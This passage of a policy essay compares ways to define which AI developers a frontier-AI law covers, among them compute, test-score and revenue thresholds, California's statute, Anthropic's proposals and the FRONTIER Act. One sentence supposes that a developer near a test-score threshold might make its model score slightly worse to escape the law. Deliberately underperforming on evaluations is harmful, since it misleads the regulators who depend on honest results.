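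The category would therefore stay small without anyone voting on a new number. As with any threshold based on test scores, it would also cover efficient developers.

The main objection to thresholds based on test scores is that a developer cannot know in advance whether the law covers its model, because test scores, unlike compute, are available only after training. California's statute lends this objection some support, since under it the Department of Technology must aim for definitions that let developers find out early.

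The year's delay partly resolves the objection. A developer who starts training in March 2027 and releases the model in November will face the mark set in November 2026, which was public before the project began. As long as the project takes less than a year, only the developer's own score is unknown. Most developers can forecast that roughly from the planned compute and their previous models. A rough forecast is enough for a developer that expects 120 or 160 to plan with confidence, but not for one that expects 139, which is too close to the mark. A developer that close could comply to be safe, but it could also be tempted to make the model do slightly worse on the tests.

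An agency could remove more of the uncertainty by fixing the threshold once a year. Suppose the statute covers any training run larger than a tenth of the largest known run, and the largest at the start of 2027 is 2 × 10^27 operations. The agency would publish a threshold of 2 × 10^26 for every run that starts that year. If the largest run then grew 4.6-fold, the threshold for 2028 would be 9.2 × 10^26. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 would know on the first day whether the law applied, though it might be tempted to delay a December start until January to avoid the law.

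This version gives up the main advantage of testing. A threshold tied to the largest training run rises with compute budgets, so it would miss any developer who reached the frontier with much less compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below it. The agency would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers seldom publish. Legislators have to choose between a definition that developers can apply early and one that follows capability closely, or use both, with compute deciding provisionally whether a model is covered and test results settling it. The EU comes close to using both, since a provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model is not among the most advanced.

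Moving definitions can also stop covering abilities that are still dangerous. In the example above, the law doesn't cover the second model scoring 146, even if that model can help a novice make a pathogen. A fixed test for particular dangerous abilities, used alongside the moving definition, would prevent this.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult industry, write a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly. The group argues that state definitions will otherwise diverge. The proposal does not address the problem of advance notice, which the agency would have to solve.

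### The dispute over 10^25

The argument in Congress has been about a fixed number. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would apply only to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

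In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a threshold of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Within a year it had raised the revenue threshold fivefold to $500 million, the figure California had adopted in the meantime.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. California's law uses the same harm figures. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside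 evaluation and incident reporting.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation, that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and that well-funded laboratories can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than their smaller rivals.

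Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25 operations. The hypothetical laboratory's $280 million run was 20 times larger, so at the same cost per operation, a run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million. A compute threshold of 10^25 alone would cover many small companies, and more each year as chips improved.

Anthropic's June framework also has a financial condition, which largely resolves his objection. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run, earns $5 million and has a research budget of $50 million is outside the framework because its revenue and research budget are both too low. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed the companies the criteria would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. A few others, such as Amazon, might belong on the list, but none of them is a start-up. The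 framework counts only revenue from AI, so Aramco's oil sales would not bring it in, although it has trained a model at about this scale.

The claim that the thresholds will eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley" has some merit, because the dollar amounts are fixed and will cover more companies as the industry grows. A company whose AI revenue starts at $60 million and doubles every year would pass $500 million in a little over three years. Companies that large are hardly most of Silicon Valley, but legislators could remove the problem by letting the amounts rise over time.

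Sacks was also replying to the leaked bill, not the June framework. His objection holds for any duties the bill attaches to the 10^25 threshold alone, as California does with its lower tier at 10^26, but it mostly fails if the bill repeats both conditions. The wording matters more than usual because the bill would override state laws. A start-up below the federal money tests might otherwise have duties under California's lower tier, and the bill could remove some of those without replacing them.

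Raising the compute threshold to match the largest models, as Sacks's comparison seems to suggest, would be a worse way to protect start-ups than the money tests, which already keep small companies out. A federal threshold of 10^27 would miss at least the Claude models that already fall below California's threshold. Both sides have something to gain, since Sacks's profession invests in start-ups and Anthropic would face the same rules as its main competitors under a law it helped to write.

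Safety advocates criticized the same bill as too weak. They objected more to its powers than to its coverage, because it sets no licensing standards for outside evaluators and makes it hard to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

### The FRONTIER Act

The critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act's definitions treat small companies differently.

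An earlier draft, Obernolte's Great American AI Act, relied on revenue, so a laboratory with rich investors and no sales could train frontier models without any duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found a laboratory that planned to build superintelligence before selling products. The FRONTIER Act closes the loophole by dropping the revenue requirement from its lowest tier. Any developer that trains past the compute threshold has transparency and incident-reporting duties from that day, not from the end of a financial year.

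Two higher tiers have dollar thresholds. Large developers have more duties, and very large ones must also hire a licensed independent organisation to assess them continuously. The thresholds for the top tier are $5 billion and $10 billion, and about five companies are expected to meet them, according to the commentary.

Legislators had to decide how the spending test should treat a laboratory that spreads the cost of its chips over several years in its accounts. Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for them. Under that wording, chips bought for training would count when the company pays for them, and spreading the cost would not delay this.

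The two federal proposals therefore have opposite flaws for companies near the thresholds. Anthropic's framework leaves out the laboratory with $40 million in revenue and $700 million in AI spending, even if it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act would include it under a compute threshold like California's. But if Congress combined the Act's lowest tier with a threshold of 10^25, the start-up with the $14 million training run would have duties from the day it passed the threshold, and Sacks's objection would be correct. Whether this mattered would depend on how heavy the duties were. A short public report is a small burden, and an incident report requires no work until there is an incident.

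According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds could keep ordinary companies from gradually coming under the law, but it would not help if developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute. Only Congress could respond to that. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the licensing rules for evaluators, but would have no such deadline for revising the thresholds.

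The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a federal minimum that also adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. They think states are more likely to act quickly.

A definition passed by Congress would also affect California's, because SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with federal law as far as that fits the purposes of the state's Act. If federal officials could raise their threshold but not lower it, the department might recommend a higher one too, unless it concluded that the higher number defeated the Act's purpose.
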